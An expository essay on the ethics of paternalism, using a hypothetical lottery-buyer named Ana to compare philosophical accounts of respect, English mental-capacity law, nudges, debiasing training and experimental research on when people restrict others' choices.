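The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes another version, based on what everyone would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. People know they could become depressed, so they might all accept a rule that lets others briefly restrain anyone who attempts suicide, to find out whether an illness is the cause and, if so, try to treat it. They might accept compulsory seat belts because they know they tend to neglect the future. Such an agreement justifies a rule for everybody, including those who object at the time.

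The argument is convincing about suicide because the restraint is short and the harm it prevents is permanent. It is much less convincing about Ana's tickets, since plenty of reasonable people would rather lose 10 dollars a week than let others manage their pocket money. Also, whoever specifies the "suitable" motives can make the imaginary public agree to almost anything.

### More options, whatever she prefers

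The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of purified preferences, offers an account of respect that doesn't depend on knowing what Ana wants. He thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, who can each ask what a policy offers them, rather than to a planner who looks after them. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes the opportunity criterion, which counts a person as better off whenever she gains options and loses none. On this view, opening a savings bank next to the lottery shop benefits Ana and closing the shop harms her, whichever she would rather use.

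The criterion suits someone like Joe, who takes whichever food is at the front of the cafeteria counter, because having more foods to choose from counts as a gain even if he has no settled ranking of them. But it can't be used to judge a change that replaces one option with another. If a state replaced its lottery with savings accounts that pay their interest as prizes, Ana would gain one option and lose another, so the criterion couldn't be used to determine whether she was better off.

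Sugden's criterion also has trouble with people who want fewer options. Kőszegi and Rabin's candy eater would be better off in a shop that sold only apples. Sugden has in mind a person who treats all her choices, past and future, as her own, and doesn't want anyone to stop her from making them. Ana doesn't fit this description when she gives her brother the cash. She gains a way of binding herself on Sunday but loses the use of 10 dollars on Friday, and the criterion provides no way to weigh the gain against the loss.

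Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that Sugden's criticisms of purified preferences don't force anyone to adopt such a radical measure. She suggests starting from a person's desires about features of the options, such as taste, cost and health. A person might combine these desires differently on different days because they are too vague to settle a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can then leave options unranked where her choices conflict, without assuming that she has a perfectly rational inner self. If she always chooses one option over another, that is evidence that the chosen option serves her desires better.

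This is a good defence of ranking options, but Thoma points out that it allows economists to overrule people when they are mistaken about means. She ends by asking why that should be acceptable. If economists defer to Ana when she is wrong about what is ultimately good for her, it isn't obvious why they should stop deferring when she is wrong about how to get it.

### Someone who answers to reasons

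In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of relating to another person. Usually people argue with each other, resent insults and feel grateful for kindness. They can also take what he called the objective attitude, and see someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. That attitude is natural towards someone in a psychotic episode, but Strawson noticed that people sometimes take it towards ordinary adults too, for instance to relieve the strain of dealing with them.

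When Ana says that somebody has to win, a brother who has read a lot about biases could easily hear only a well-known error in judging probabilities, and not an argument he might answer. If he respects her as someone who responds to reasons, he tells her why he thinks she is wrong and listens to her reply. On Friday he asks what has changed since Sunday. She might say that a colleague is leaving and the whole office is buying tickets together, which he couldn't have guessed from psychology.

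Listening to Ana doesn't settle who should decide if she and her helper still disagree. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that people have the authority to demand, within limits, that others let them make their own choices. In his view, paternalism is therefore objectionable mainly because it disregards this authority, rather than because the helper is likely to be wrong. A chess master who moves a beginner's knight makes a choice that belonged to the beginner, even if it's the best move.

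Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, similarly argues that what is wrong with paternalism is that the helper substitutes his own judgement for the other person's. On this view, giving Ana an argument isn't paternalistic because it works through her judgement, and neither is holding her cash if she has agreed to it. Cholbi adds that some substitutions are worse than others. Someone who wants a friend to be more frugal might insist on no birthday presents, or might secretly block the advertisements on the friend's computer that lead him to overspend. Cholbi thinks blocking them is more objectionable because it interferes further with how the friend makes up his mind.

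He also thinks that overruling someone's ends is generally worse than overruling her means, because some powers of reasoning are more central than others to who a person is. This partly answers Thoma. It gives Ana's brother a reason to be more reluctant to tell her that she shouldn't value excitement than to tell her that the lottery is a poor way to get rich, but it doesn't give him permission to stop her.

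### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back. Mill thought this was no real infringement of the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, people should warn him and then let him cross, since he alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill did not apply this rule to children, the delirious, or people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

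Soft paternalists generalise from this case. They would hold the man long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous, and let him cross if he knows and still wants to, even if he wants to die. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes permissible to stop him anyway.

Joel Feinberg turned the soft view into a test for laws. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), that the state may prevent someone from harming himself only when his conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. In his later book *Harm to Self* (1986), the graver and less reversible the harm, the more fully voluntary the choice must be. On this view, Ana needs to know more to spend her retirement fund on tickets than to spend 10 dollars on them.

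Her false belief about the odds puts her in much the same position as the man at the bridge. She wants a ticket with one chance in 200,000, and the shop doesn't sell one. Her brother can therefore stop her at the door for long enough to tell her the true figure. The hard question is what he may do if she has heard it, can repeat it correctly, and still reaches for her purse. He may suspect that a bias is at work, but whether that makes her purchase non-voluntary depends on how much he requires of a voluntary choice:

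| What a voluntary choice requires | Ana's purchase after she has learned the odds | How she could pass the test and still buy |
|---|---|---|
| She knows what she is buying and nobody is forcing her | Voluntary | By showing that she understands the odds |
| No false belief or passing state of mind changed her decision | Voluntary unless excitement at the counter explains it | By making the same choice on a calm afternoon |
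| No bias of any kind influenced her | Probably not voluntary | She couldn't, because nobody is free of bias |

If her brother adopts the last standard, he can call himself a soft paternalist and still block the door every week. He may shift to it without noticing, saying first that Ana doesn't know the odds, then that she knows them but doesn't really appreciate them, and finally that she would stop if she did. By then he will accept only her agreement with him as proof that she appreciates the odds. A fair test must allow her to pass and still buy the tickets.

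Bernheim later devised a test for deciding which choices economists may disregard, and it would help here. As Thoma reports it, a person's choice counts as a mistake only if it rests on a belief about her options that conflicts with the information available to her, and if she would have chosen differently without that false belief. Suppose the true odds are printed on the back of the ticket. Ana's purchase meets the first condition, but it counts as a mistake only if she would have kept her money had she got the odds right. Bernheim's test is about welfare rather than voluntariness, but it has the advantage of requiring the brother to identify a particular false belief and show that it changed Ana's choice.

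Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as voluntary. John Kleinig noted that a biased choice isn't voluntary if that requires ideal rationality and information, but is voluntary by the ordinary standard for holding people responsible. A smoker who half-ignores the warnings on the packet is responsible for lighting up. A soft paternalist who wants to stop him needs to explain why we shouldn't defer to his choice if it is voluntary enough for us to blame him for it.

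### Conly's case for coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks this search for a dividing line is hopeless and that the state should often overrule people's choices. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she recommends banning cigarettes and trans fats, shrinking restaurant portions, requiring people to save more and limiting how much they can borrow.

Her argument starts from the premise that the reason to defer to people is that they are well suited to run their own lives. Psychologists have found that they often aren't. Most employees, for example, stay in or out of a pension plan depending on which is the default, although nearly all of them want money to retire on. Most drivers think they are better than average. Intelligent and careful people make such errors too, even when they know about them.

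Conly then points to interference that almost everyone accepts. If the person beside her is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it's a sports drink, and won't believe her warning, she will grab his arm. Patients can't buy many medicines without a prescription, even if they have read a great deal about their symptoms. These people lack knowledge or can't apply it properly, and Conly argues that the smoker differs from them only in degree. He knows that smoking kills but doesn't apply this to himself, so she says he "kinda" knows the dangers. She would decide each case by weighing the benefits of interfering against the harms, including how much people would hate it.

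Conly wants to help people reach their own ends, and doesn't claim to know which ends are worth having. In her lottery example, someone who plays because the suspense is fun has made no mistake, but someone who plays because she thinks she has a reasonable chance of getting rich has chosen a bad means to her own end. Conly dismisses the usual defence that a ticket buys the chance to dream. If players grasped the odds, she says, they might as well dream of finding a million dollars in the street, which costs nothing. Her dismissal seems too quick, since people also pay for novels because they enjoy imagining themselves in stories they know are false.

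The weakest part of her case may be the claim that milder measures don't work. She relied on figures showing that about 20% of American adults, and a similar share of high-school students, smoked despite decades of warnings and taxes. By 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, those shares had fallen to about 12% and 2% respectively, without a national ban on cigarettes. Some teenagers had taken up vaping instead, and coercive rules such as indoor smoking bans contributed to the decline. Still, a cost–benefit case for prohibition has to compare it with the best alternative, and the alternatives have worked better than she expected.

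The other objections to her argument are of two kinds, which Arneson (1998) distinguishes in *Paternalism*. Some critics say paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. Others say it violates a right to autonomy whether or not it works.

### Whether correction is an insult

Seana Shiffrin, who belongs to the second group, describes paternalism as an intrusion into a person's range of agency and an insult to it, because the helper takes over the other person's decision, believing he will make it better. Jonathan Quong thinks the helper judges the other person's abilities negatively but needn't think his own are superior. Quong's version fits Ana's brother if he is as weak-willed as she is and just isn't the one standing at the counter.

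Conly replies that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities can't be an insult. Assuming that a man in the street can't do quantum mechanics doesn't insult him, and a doctor who tells a patient to lose weight isn't like a stranger who shouts "You are fat!" from a car. She also denies that the laws she proposes would rank some people above others, since everyone is prone to the same errors. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish the "planner" who writes a shopping list at home from the "doer" who stands hungry in front of the bakery counter. Conly thinks citizens can act as planners when they make laws, and so protect themselves as doers.

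That is a strong reply to the charge of inequality when voters pass a law that binds them all. It doesn't help Ana's brother, who would be making a rule for Ana and not for himself. It also doesn't answer Darwall, who never said that the paternalist misjudges anyone's abilities; the chess master, for example, was right about the knight.

Conly challenges the authority that Darwall appeals to. She says that the state burdens people for the sake of others, by taxing them or stopping them from hitting their neighbours, and that no one calls this disrespectful. It should be easier, she argues, to justify burdening someone for her own benefit. She borrows an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which someone lies unconscious under a fallen tree. It is permissible to cut off her leg to save her life, but not to cut off another unconscious person's leg for that purpose.

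But Conly acknowledges that most people, including Thomson, would respect the trapped woman's decision if she were awake and refused. So the fact that she is the one who benefits can't be enough to justify the operation, since she would benefit just as much awake. The difference is that she could then refuse. Conly is right that the authority of her refusal needs a defence, and Cholbi offers one when he argues that people can be owed deference even when they reason imperfectly. But he also treats paternalism as only a presumptive wrong, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Conly and Cholbi could probably agree about antifreeze, and would disagree mainly about how much good a ban on Ana's tickets would have to do to be justified.

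### The helper's own errors

Critics also object on practical grounds that lawmakers have biases too. Edward Glaeser argues that they will choose worse for Ana than she would for herself, because they have less to lose from her mistakes and because lobbyists can influence a few officials more easily than the whole public. Whitman and Rizzo add that officials tend to prefer whatever looks like the middle course. If a town lowers its speed limit from 45 to 35 and gets used to it, 25 will soon look moderate, so one modest rule can lead to another that nobody would have accepted at the start.

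Conly replies to Glaeser that the people with the most to lose are also the most tempted. A man looking at a house he can't afford is already planning the parties he will give there, while his representative can look at the figures calmly. She replies to Whitman and Rizzo that laws against harming others also rely on vague ideas and biased lawmakers, and that people keep those laws and try to repair them.

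Not being tempted gives Ana's brother a real advantage every Friday, but it also makes him a poor judge of what the tickets give her. Similarly, the representative who isn't dreaming about parties may not know how much the buyer likes having friends round. Conly concedes a good deal of this when she rules out arranged marriages and compulsory careers. She says nobody knows enough to predict who will be happy with whom or who has talent, and she recalls the studio report that Fred Astaire couldn't sing or act and could dance "a little".

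The same ignorance limits Conly's claim to correct only people's means. A helper can't say that tickets are a bad means without knowing what Ana wants, and he can't learn that from her behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts someone who really prefers safety to convenience with a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair. Making the first wear a seat belt corrects his means, but making the second wear a helmet overrides his ends, and a law that applies to everyone treats such people alike. Conly would answer that a law can be worth having even if it treats a few people badly. That may be true of helmets, but then the law doesn't help those few get what they want.

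### Making one's own mistakes

Mill believed that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, grow only with use. If others always stop someone from choosing badly, that person may never learn to choose well. Some writers make the simpler claim that people learn from the results of their mistakes.

Conly answers that many lessons come too late, as with a diagnosis of lung cancer, and that people often don't learn them anyway. Year after year, they underestimate how long new projects will take. She says people who buy a lottery ticket every week don't learn from doing so that it is a poor use of money.

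Ana's figures support this. Over 40 years she buys 10,400 tickets. If each had a one in 200,000 chance of winning, as she believes, she would have about a 95% chance of never winning. At the true odds, that chance is about 99.5%. The two are so close that 40 years of losing can't correct her belief. But this is a weak argument for banning tickets, because anyone could tell her the true odds in a sentence.

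Ana can learn other things from experience that nobody else could tell her, such as whether she misses the draw when she skips it or how it feels to pay a surprise bill out of savings. Learning them does her little harm, and she can act on them the following week. The value of making one's own mistakes is therefore a good reason to leave small, reversible and informative choices alone, but a weak reason to allow a mistake that does serious, irreversible harm, such as drinking antifreeze.

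Conly thinks the laws she proposes would make people better at choosing. She cites Aristotle's view that people acquire good habits by making good decisions, even under guidance. This is plausible for children and anyone who agrees with the guidance. But an adult who can't buy cigarettes legally hasn't decided anything, and may learn only how to get them illegally.

### When acceptance is disrespectful

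Her brother may avoid all these objections by leaving Ana alone, depending on why he does so. If he thinks she is making a mistake but that the money is hers, he can believe what she says on Sunday and still not interfere on Friday. If he tells her that her purchases prove she never wanted to save, he still lets her spend the money, but he dismisses what she told him and denies her standing to say what she wants.

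The consequences are worse if she asks for help. Suppose she offers him the 10 dollars on Sunday and he refuses because "we both know you'd rather play". He has overruled her actual decision in favour of one he attributes to her. Caplan's drinker is in the same position when his friends take each relapse as an admission that he would rather drink. On any of the accounts of respect above, they would owe him a better response, because he has asked for support, the support may serve his deepest commitments, it would give him an option he lacks, and he has offered reasons that deserve an answer.

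Respecting a person's agency doesn't require believing everything they say. People do deceive themselves and make excuses, and Ana's brother may have good evidence that she won't keep her resolution. He can tell her so, ask what would be different this time, and let her reply, while still treating her as someone who responds to reasons. He takes the objective attitude when he dismisses in advance anything she might say as part of her self-deception, so that no reply could count as a reason.

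Cholbi points out that withholding information from a person for her own good is also paternalistic, even though it doesn't change how she deliberates. If Ana's brother knows the true odds but keeps them to himself so as not to spoil her daydream, he may be right that the daydream is worth more than the truth, but he has decided this for her without giving her a say.

### Where the law draws the line

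Courts face the bridge question whenever a patient refuses treatment that would save her life. In England and Wales they answer it under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Act presumes that an adult can make her own decisions, and it forbids anyone to treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. To overrule her, a court must find that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of the following:

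- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate her decision

Ana's bias about the odds falls far short of this, because nearly everyone misjudges small probabilities and a common error isn't an impairment under the Act. English law has in effect rejected the most demanding standard of voluntariness, at least for adults with no disorder of the mind.

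The requirement to "use or weigh" information is the hardest to apply. Because of it, the anorexia patients whom Tan and colleagues interviewed could do well on a test of understanding and reasoning and still lack legal capacity. In 2012 a judge considered the case of E, a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia who was refusing food. She was intelligent and understood that she would die. The judge found that her fear of gaining weight was so strong that she couldn't weigh the advantages of eating against it, and he authorised doctors to feed her by force.

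A judge risks deciding that a patient can't weigh the facts because she weighs them differently from him. Another judge avoided this mistake in 2015, in a case about a woman of 50 who refused dialysis after a suicide attempt. She said she had lost her "sparkle" and didn't want to grow old without it. He accepted that many people would find her reasons shallow or even immoral, but concluded that she had weighed the facts by her own values, and he let her refusal stand. She died soon afterwards. The two judgments are consistent if E's fear prevented her from giving weight to anything else, whereas the second woman considered her options and disliked them. Telling these apart requires judging how a patient thinks, which can't be done with a test of memory or comprehension.

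If a patient lacks capacity, the Act requires others to act in her best interests, which includes considering her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further, telling governments to replace decisions made on people's behalf with support for making their own, and rejecting capacity tests like the English one as discriminatory. If nobody can find out what a person wants despite serious efforts, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

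The convention doesn't define "will" or "preferences", or explain what to do when they conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler argued in 2019 that a person's will consists of her deeply held and fairly stable values and commitments, while her preferences are what she wants at the moment. When illness makes the two conflict, he thinks doctors should usually follow her will. This view is close to respect as non-alienation, and it lets a doctor treat a manic patient who is giving away her house, if she had never been that generous before.

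Critics object that the text mentions both will and preferences without saying which takes priority. If professionals may decide which of a patient's statements express her will, they may end up overruling her much as they did before, while describing it more kindly. The objection is especially strong for anorexia, because some patients say that the illness is who they are, and their doctors would have to classify that statement as a preference rather than an expression of will.

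Both sides see some promise in advance directives, in which a person who is well writes down what should happen when she isn't. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask doctors to admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts spending, even if she objects at the time. The committee thinks she should state in the directive when it takes effect, so that nobody has to assess her capacity first. Ana could do the same with a note to her brother on Sunday. If either woman later demanded to tear up her instructions, the doctors or the brother would still have to decide what to do.

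## Ways of helping someone change, and which of them respect her

Ana's note asks her brother to hold her cash, but he could also help her by doing much less or much more. The table starts with the methods that leave the most up to Ana. The last three columns show whether each method respects her if respect means, respectively, leaving her the final say, serving her deeper commitments, or treating her as someone who responds to reasons.

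| Method | What it looks like for Ana | Final say | Deeper commitments | Answering to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering when asked | She asks what her chances are and he tells her | Hers | Helps only if she thinks of asking | Respectful |
| Volunteering facts | He tells her the odds unasked | Hers, though she didn't choose to hear them | Helps if thrift matters more to her than the daydream | Respectful |
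| Arguing | He tries to convince her to save | Hers, unless he wears her down | Helps if he argues from what she cares about | Respectful if he listens to her replies |
| Teaching a skill | He shows her how to judge small chances | Hers | Helps whatever they are | Respectful, and improves her reasoning |
| Offering to bind her | He offers to hold her cash until Saturday | Hers on Sunday, disputed on Friday | Helps if the Sunday plan expresses them | Respectful if they talk it through first |
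| Nudging | Her bank saves 10 dollars every Friday morning unless she cancels | Hers, if she knows she can cancel | Helps if the bank has guessed them correctly | Doubtful if it relies on her not thinking about it |
| Removing the option | The state closes the lottery | Lost | Helps if thrift is one of them | Disrespectful unless she had a say in the decision |

A method further down the table isn't always harder to live with. Ana might mind a bank transfer she can cancel in a minute less than a brother who argues with her every Friday.

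### Telling her the odds

Answering a question is the easiest method to defend, because Ana decides whether to hear the answer. But someone who thinks her chance is one in 200,000 has no reason to ask. If her brother waits for her to ask, she may never find out that she is wrong.

If he volunteers the figure, he corrects her error, but she can no longer choose not to know, which she might have preferred in order to keep the daydream. He could first ask whether she wants to know the real odds. That is polite, but she could guess from the question that the odds are bad, since people rarely ask before sharing good news.

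### When an argument is disrespectful

Argument seems to be the clearest example of respectful influence. Cholbi notes that Mill ruled out compulsion but allowed "remonstrating", "reasoning", "persuading" and "entreating". But Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone good reasons is paternalistic when the persuader is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide.

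Suppose Ana's brother sends her an accurate article about lotteries every Thursday because he doubts that she will think about them herself. The timing makes his doubt obvious, and the 10 dollars are hers to spend. A colleague who mentions the same article over lunch because he found it interesting gives her the same reasons without showing doubt in her or intruding on how she spends her money.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful. Tsai thinks this is because it undermines the value of the person's life, but the comment argues that it's because it goes against her will. On that view, the Thursday articles stop being objectionable once Ana asks for them, even if her brother still doubts her judgement, and become objectionable if she has told him to stop, even if he thinks highly of her judgement. This seems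 closer to what people complain about, since they often put up with a friend's low opinion of their judgement but not with a friend who won't drop the subject.

Some beliefs are also harder to discuss respectfully than others. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, defines persuasion as offering someone reasons, or encouraging her to reflect on them, so that her own appreciation of those reasons changes her beliefs. He assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, but take those beliefs as proof that they think well. On that assumption, a persuader has only three options, and all are bad.

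Ana might be in a similar position if she believes that her office is "due" a win and she and her colleagues talk about this every Friday. Her brother can ignore the belief's social value to her, which is insensitive. He can tell her that she holds it only to fit in, which is insulting. Or he can quietly find her some friends who don't gamble, so that she no longer needs the belief. Marshall would call this last approach manipulation, because it treats her personal reasons as tools for changing her mind.

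Marshall claims only a presumption against such persuasion, which he thinks other considerations often outweigh. His argument also applies only to beliefs with these personal functions. Ana's estimate that her chance is one in 200,000 probably has no such function, so her brother can correct it without much risk of disrespecting her.

Ana's brother may also wrong her by saying nothing. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. A brother who never mentions the lottery because he thinks Ana is beyond reasoning with distrusts her as much as the one who sends the articles. So silence isn't always more respectful than argument. Whether he speaks matters less than whether Ana could change his mind and whether she can end the conversation.

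### Managing what she knows

Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry to improve her beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced this idea in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), using examples of withheld evidence. For instance, judges may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors are likely to give them too much weight. Goldman thought such control could be justified if it led people to more accurate beliefs.

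Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argued that people can't be relied on to correct their own biases, because they tend to think biases affect other people more than themselves. He would allow interference without consulting them if two conditions are met. The evidence must show that the interference is highly likely to improve the beliefs of everyone affected, and other relevant reasons, such as moral ones, must not count against it.

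Suppose a shop assistant in Ana's town wins the lottery jackpot, and Ana's brother hides the newspaper because he thinks the story will make her overestimate her chances of winning. He may be right, but the jury example does little to justify hiding it. Jurors decide what happens to someone else, and a defendant shouldn't go to prison because of their biases, whereas nobody else needs protection from Ana's estimate of her chances. Her brother could instead show her the story and point out that about 2 million tickets are sold for every winner.

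Her brother can also mislead her by telling her only true stories, all of them about gamblers who lost their homes. Whether this is persuasion or manipulation depends partly on what he believes. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), describes manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards the manipulator himself thinks they should meet. If the brother thinks 10 dollars a week poses no danger to Ana's home, he is trying to give her a fear he considers unwarranted. If he told the same stories to a sister who was borrowing against her house to gamble, he would be trying to give her a fear that fits the facts.

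This account explains why an emotional appeal can be honest. But it also excuses a fanatic who sincerely thinks every ticket leads to ruin, so it helps to add a test that doesn't depend on the speaker's beliefs. Ana's brother can ask whether his stories would still affect her if she knew how he had chosen them. An argument usually passes this test, because a person can know that someone is trying to convince her and still find his reasons good.

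### Teaching her to judge odds

Ana's brother could help her get better at reaching her own conclusions instead of giving her his. Early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports better results from a single session in which people either played a computer game or watched a video. One experiment covered three biases, including looking mainly for evidence that confirms what one already thinks, and another covered three more, including anchoring. The games, which gave people practice and personal feedback, reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both points.

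People may do well on such a test because it resembles the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore tested whether the training worked when nothing reminded people of it. They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis.

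This is encouraging, but it is one case study with business and management students. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed the research on whether such training lasts and transfers. They found only 12 adequate studies, only one of which tested transfer to a different context, and concluded that there was not enough evidence that the training substantially improves decisions in real life.

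Psychologists call an intervention a "boost" if it improves a person's own skill at deciding. In *Boosting* (2025), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig present boosts as an alternative to steering people, one that doesn't rely on a benevolent person to arrange the options. A boost usually needs the learner's cooperation, and she can use the skill for aims the teacher doesn't share.

One well-studied boost is to replace probabilities with counts of people. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught one group to solve probability problems this way and another to put the numbers into a formula. Both could apply what they had learned to new problems, but those who used counts learned more at first and retained it better. Ana's brother could ask her to imagine 200 people who each buy five tickets a week for 40 years. About ten of them would win at the odds she believes in, but only about one would at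 the true odds. Most people find this easier to grasp than the difference between one in 200,000 and one in 2 million.

Learning from experience can go wrong, though. In *Debiasing on a Roll* (2015), Abel, Cole and Zia had people in South Africa roll dice until they got a six, then compare this with the much longer odds of winning the national lottery. The more rolls someone needed, the less she gambled afterwards. Since the effect depended on luck, the exercise hadn't taught people the odds.

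Some boosts teach people to rearrange their own surroundings. Ana might learn that she buys tickets mainly when she passes the counter with cash, and decide to walk home by another street. Someone else could have steered her onto that street, but here she chooses the route herself and can change back whenever she likes.

### Offering to bind her, and nudging her

If Ana knows the odds and still regrets her purchases, explaining them won't help, but offering to hold her cash might. A scheme called GAMSTOP offers similar help on a much larger scale. It lets people in Great Britain bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel before the period ends. Such a long ban would be alarming if someone else imposed it, but people who sign up choose it for themselves.

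But her brother should only offer, and let her decline. If he keeps asking until she hands over the money, her agreement shows that she wanted him to stop. The gym members who signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less give him another reason to make sure she understands what she is agreeing to.

A nudge takes effect without her agreement. If her bank saves 10 dollars every Friday unless she cancels, she can still have the money, but she has to do something to get it. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says nudgers think people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. He adds that nudgers might also support mandates and bans where the evidence of harm is very strong. So he respects a refusal partly because the chooser knows her own life, and that reason no longer holds if someone else clearly knows better. Darwall would want a firmer commitment to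 respecting her refusal, because he thinks the choice belongs to her in any case.

Researchers disagree about how much nudges change behaviour. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. This means a typical person who was nudged would score higher than about 67% of those who weren't, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect. But researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this, the average fell to 0.04, or about 52%, and they could not rule out zero.

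Statistical corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this problem by obtaining all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", 126 trials involving 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Many of the units' nudges were redesigned letters or emails, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what a government can expect from these.

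It is a poor guide to defaults, which the units rarely tested and which often have larger effects, at least at first. But even these effects shrink. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine American pension plans and accounted for people who opted out, changed jobs or withdrew their savings. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Ana could likewise spend the 10 dollars she saved on tickets the following week.

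A default can influence people who know about it, so it doesn't have to manipulate them by going unnoticed. *Warning: You Are about to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which people filled in hypothetical instructions for their medical care at the end of life. The forms had options already selected to favour either prolonging life or comfort, and these defaults still influenced people who had been told about them. A bank can therefore tell Ana why it moves the money and probably lose little of the effect, which removes the best excuse for secrecy. But if she keeps the transfer only because cancelling it is a chore, we learn little about whether she accepts its purpose.

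In online experiments in three countries, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) found that most participants accepted soft government interventions such as defaults. But a substantial minority wanted the government only to provide information, including some who thought the soft intervention would work better.

Removing the option can have a much larger effect than any of these. Ingeborg Lund (2009) surveyed former slot machine players after Norway banned the machines in 2007, and found that they gambled less and had fewer gambling problems. There was little sign that they had switched to other games, which counts against the common claim that bans only move the problem elsewhere. The survey couldn't show how much the ban took away from players who had enjoyed the machines without harm.

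### Whether people prefer to inform or to restrict

People are more willing to correct someone's mistake than to take the choice away, at least when they know what the other person wants. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) asked 8,004 Americans whether to intervene in a stranger's choice between 4 dollars for certain and an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing. The stranger was going to gamble because he had the odds wrong, but would have preferred the 4 dollars if he had known them. Some participants could cancel his choice and give him the 4 dollars, and others could tell him the odds and let him choose. Both methods led to the same outcome, but only about a third of participants who could cancel his choice did so, while more than 85% of those who could tell him the odds did.

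It made little difference whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds or received false information. Republicans also behaved much like other participants, which suggests that political disputes about paternalism may be more about its consequences than its principles.

In a second study, Bartling and colleagues added a group who had to pick an option for the stranger rather than leave the decision to him. About 70% picked the 4 dollars. By comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that 35% of people will do whatever gets the stranger what he prefers, even if that means restricting his choice. Another 34% want him to get what he prefers but won't take away his choice. A further 17.5% seem to think that he would be better off with the gamble, whatever he prefers. So some people who oppose a ban object to its aim rather than to coercion itself.

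Participants in that experiment were told what the stranger wanted, an advantage Ana's brother doesn't have. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports an experiment in Cologne in which 303 people decided which payments would be available to later participants, without being told what those participants wanted. A typical menu offered 15 euros in six months, or 2 euros now and 9 later, or 4 euros now and 2 later. The people deciding could express an opinion without removing an option, by writing the later participant a message or marking any option as inadvisable. They still removed the least patient option about a third of the time, and most of those who removed options thought this would make the other person better off. One explained that he "wanted to protect him from himself".

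Participants who restricted other people's options seem to have disapproved of impatience itself. If they had been trying to correct present bias, they should have restricted options less often when every payment was a week later, because no immediate money could tempt anyone, but they did so at least as often. More patient participants imposed more patience on others, and participants tended to overestimate how much other people's choices would resemble their own.

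Ambuehl and colleagues also found that participants were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and regretful than with people who said they were impatient and happy about it. Ana would presumably want her brother to take her Sunday regrets into account in the same way, but his own attitude to thrift is likely to influence him too.

Knowledge can protect people from interference. In experiments on a choice between a lottery and a safe sum, Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, found that interventions fell by more than 60% when the chooser was fully informed. But people who intervened favoured safety more than their own tastes or the chooser's could explain. They imposed the safe option 80% of the time when both they and the chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery only 52% of the time when both preferred that. If Ana and her brother both loved gambling, he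 might still choose the savings account for her because nobody would blame him for it.

Only about 3% of Grossmann's participants seemed to keep the chooser ignorant strategically and then use her ignorance as a reason to intervene. But an official who controls both the information and the rules can do the same to a whole population. Gentler methods also won't necessarily replace harsher ones. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, found that people added waiting periods to hard limits on risky choices instead of replacing the limits.

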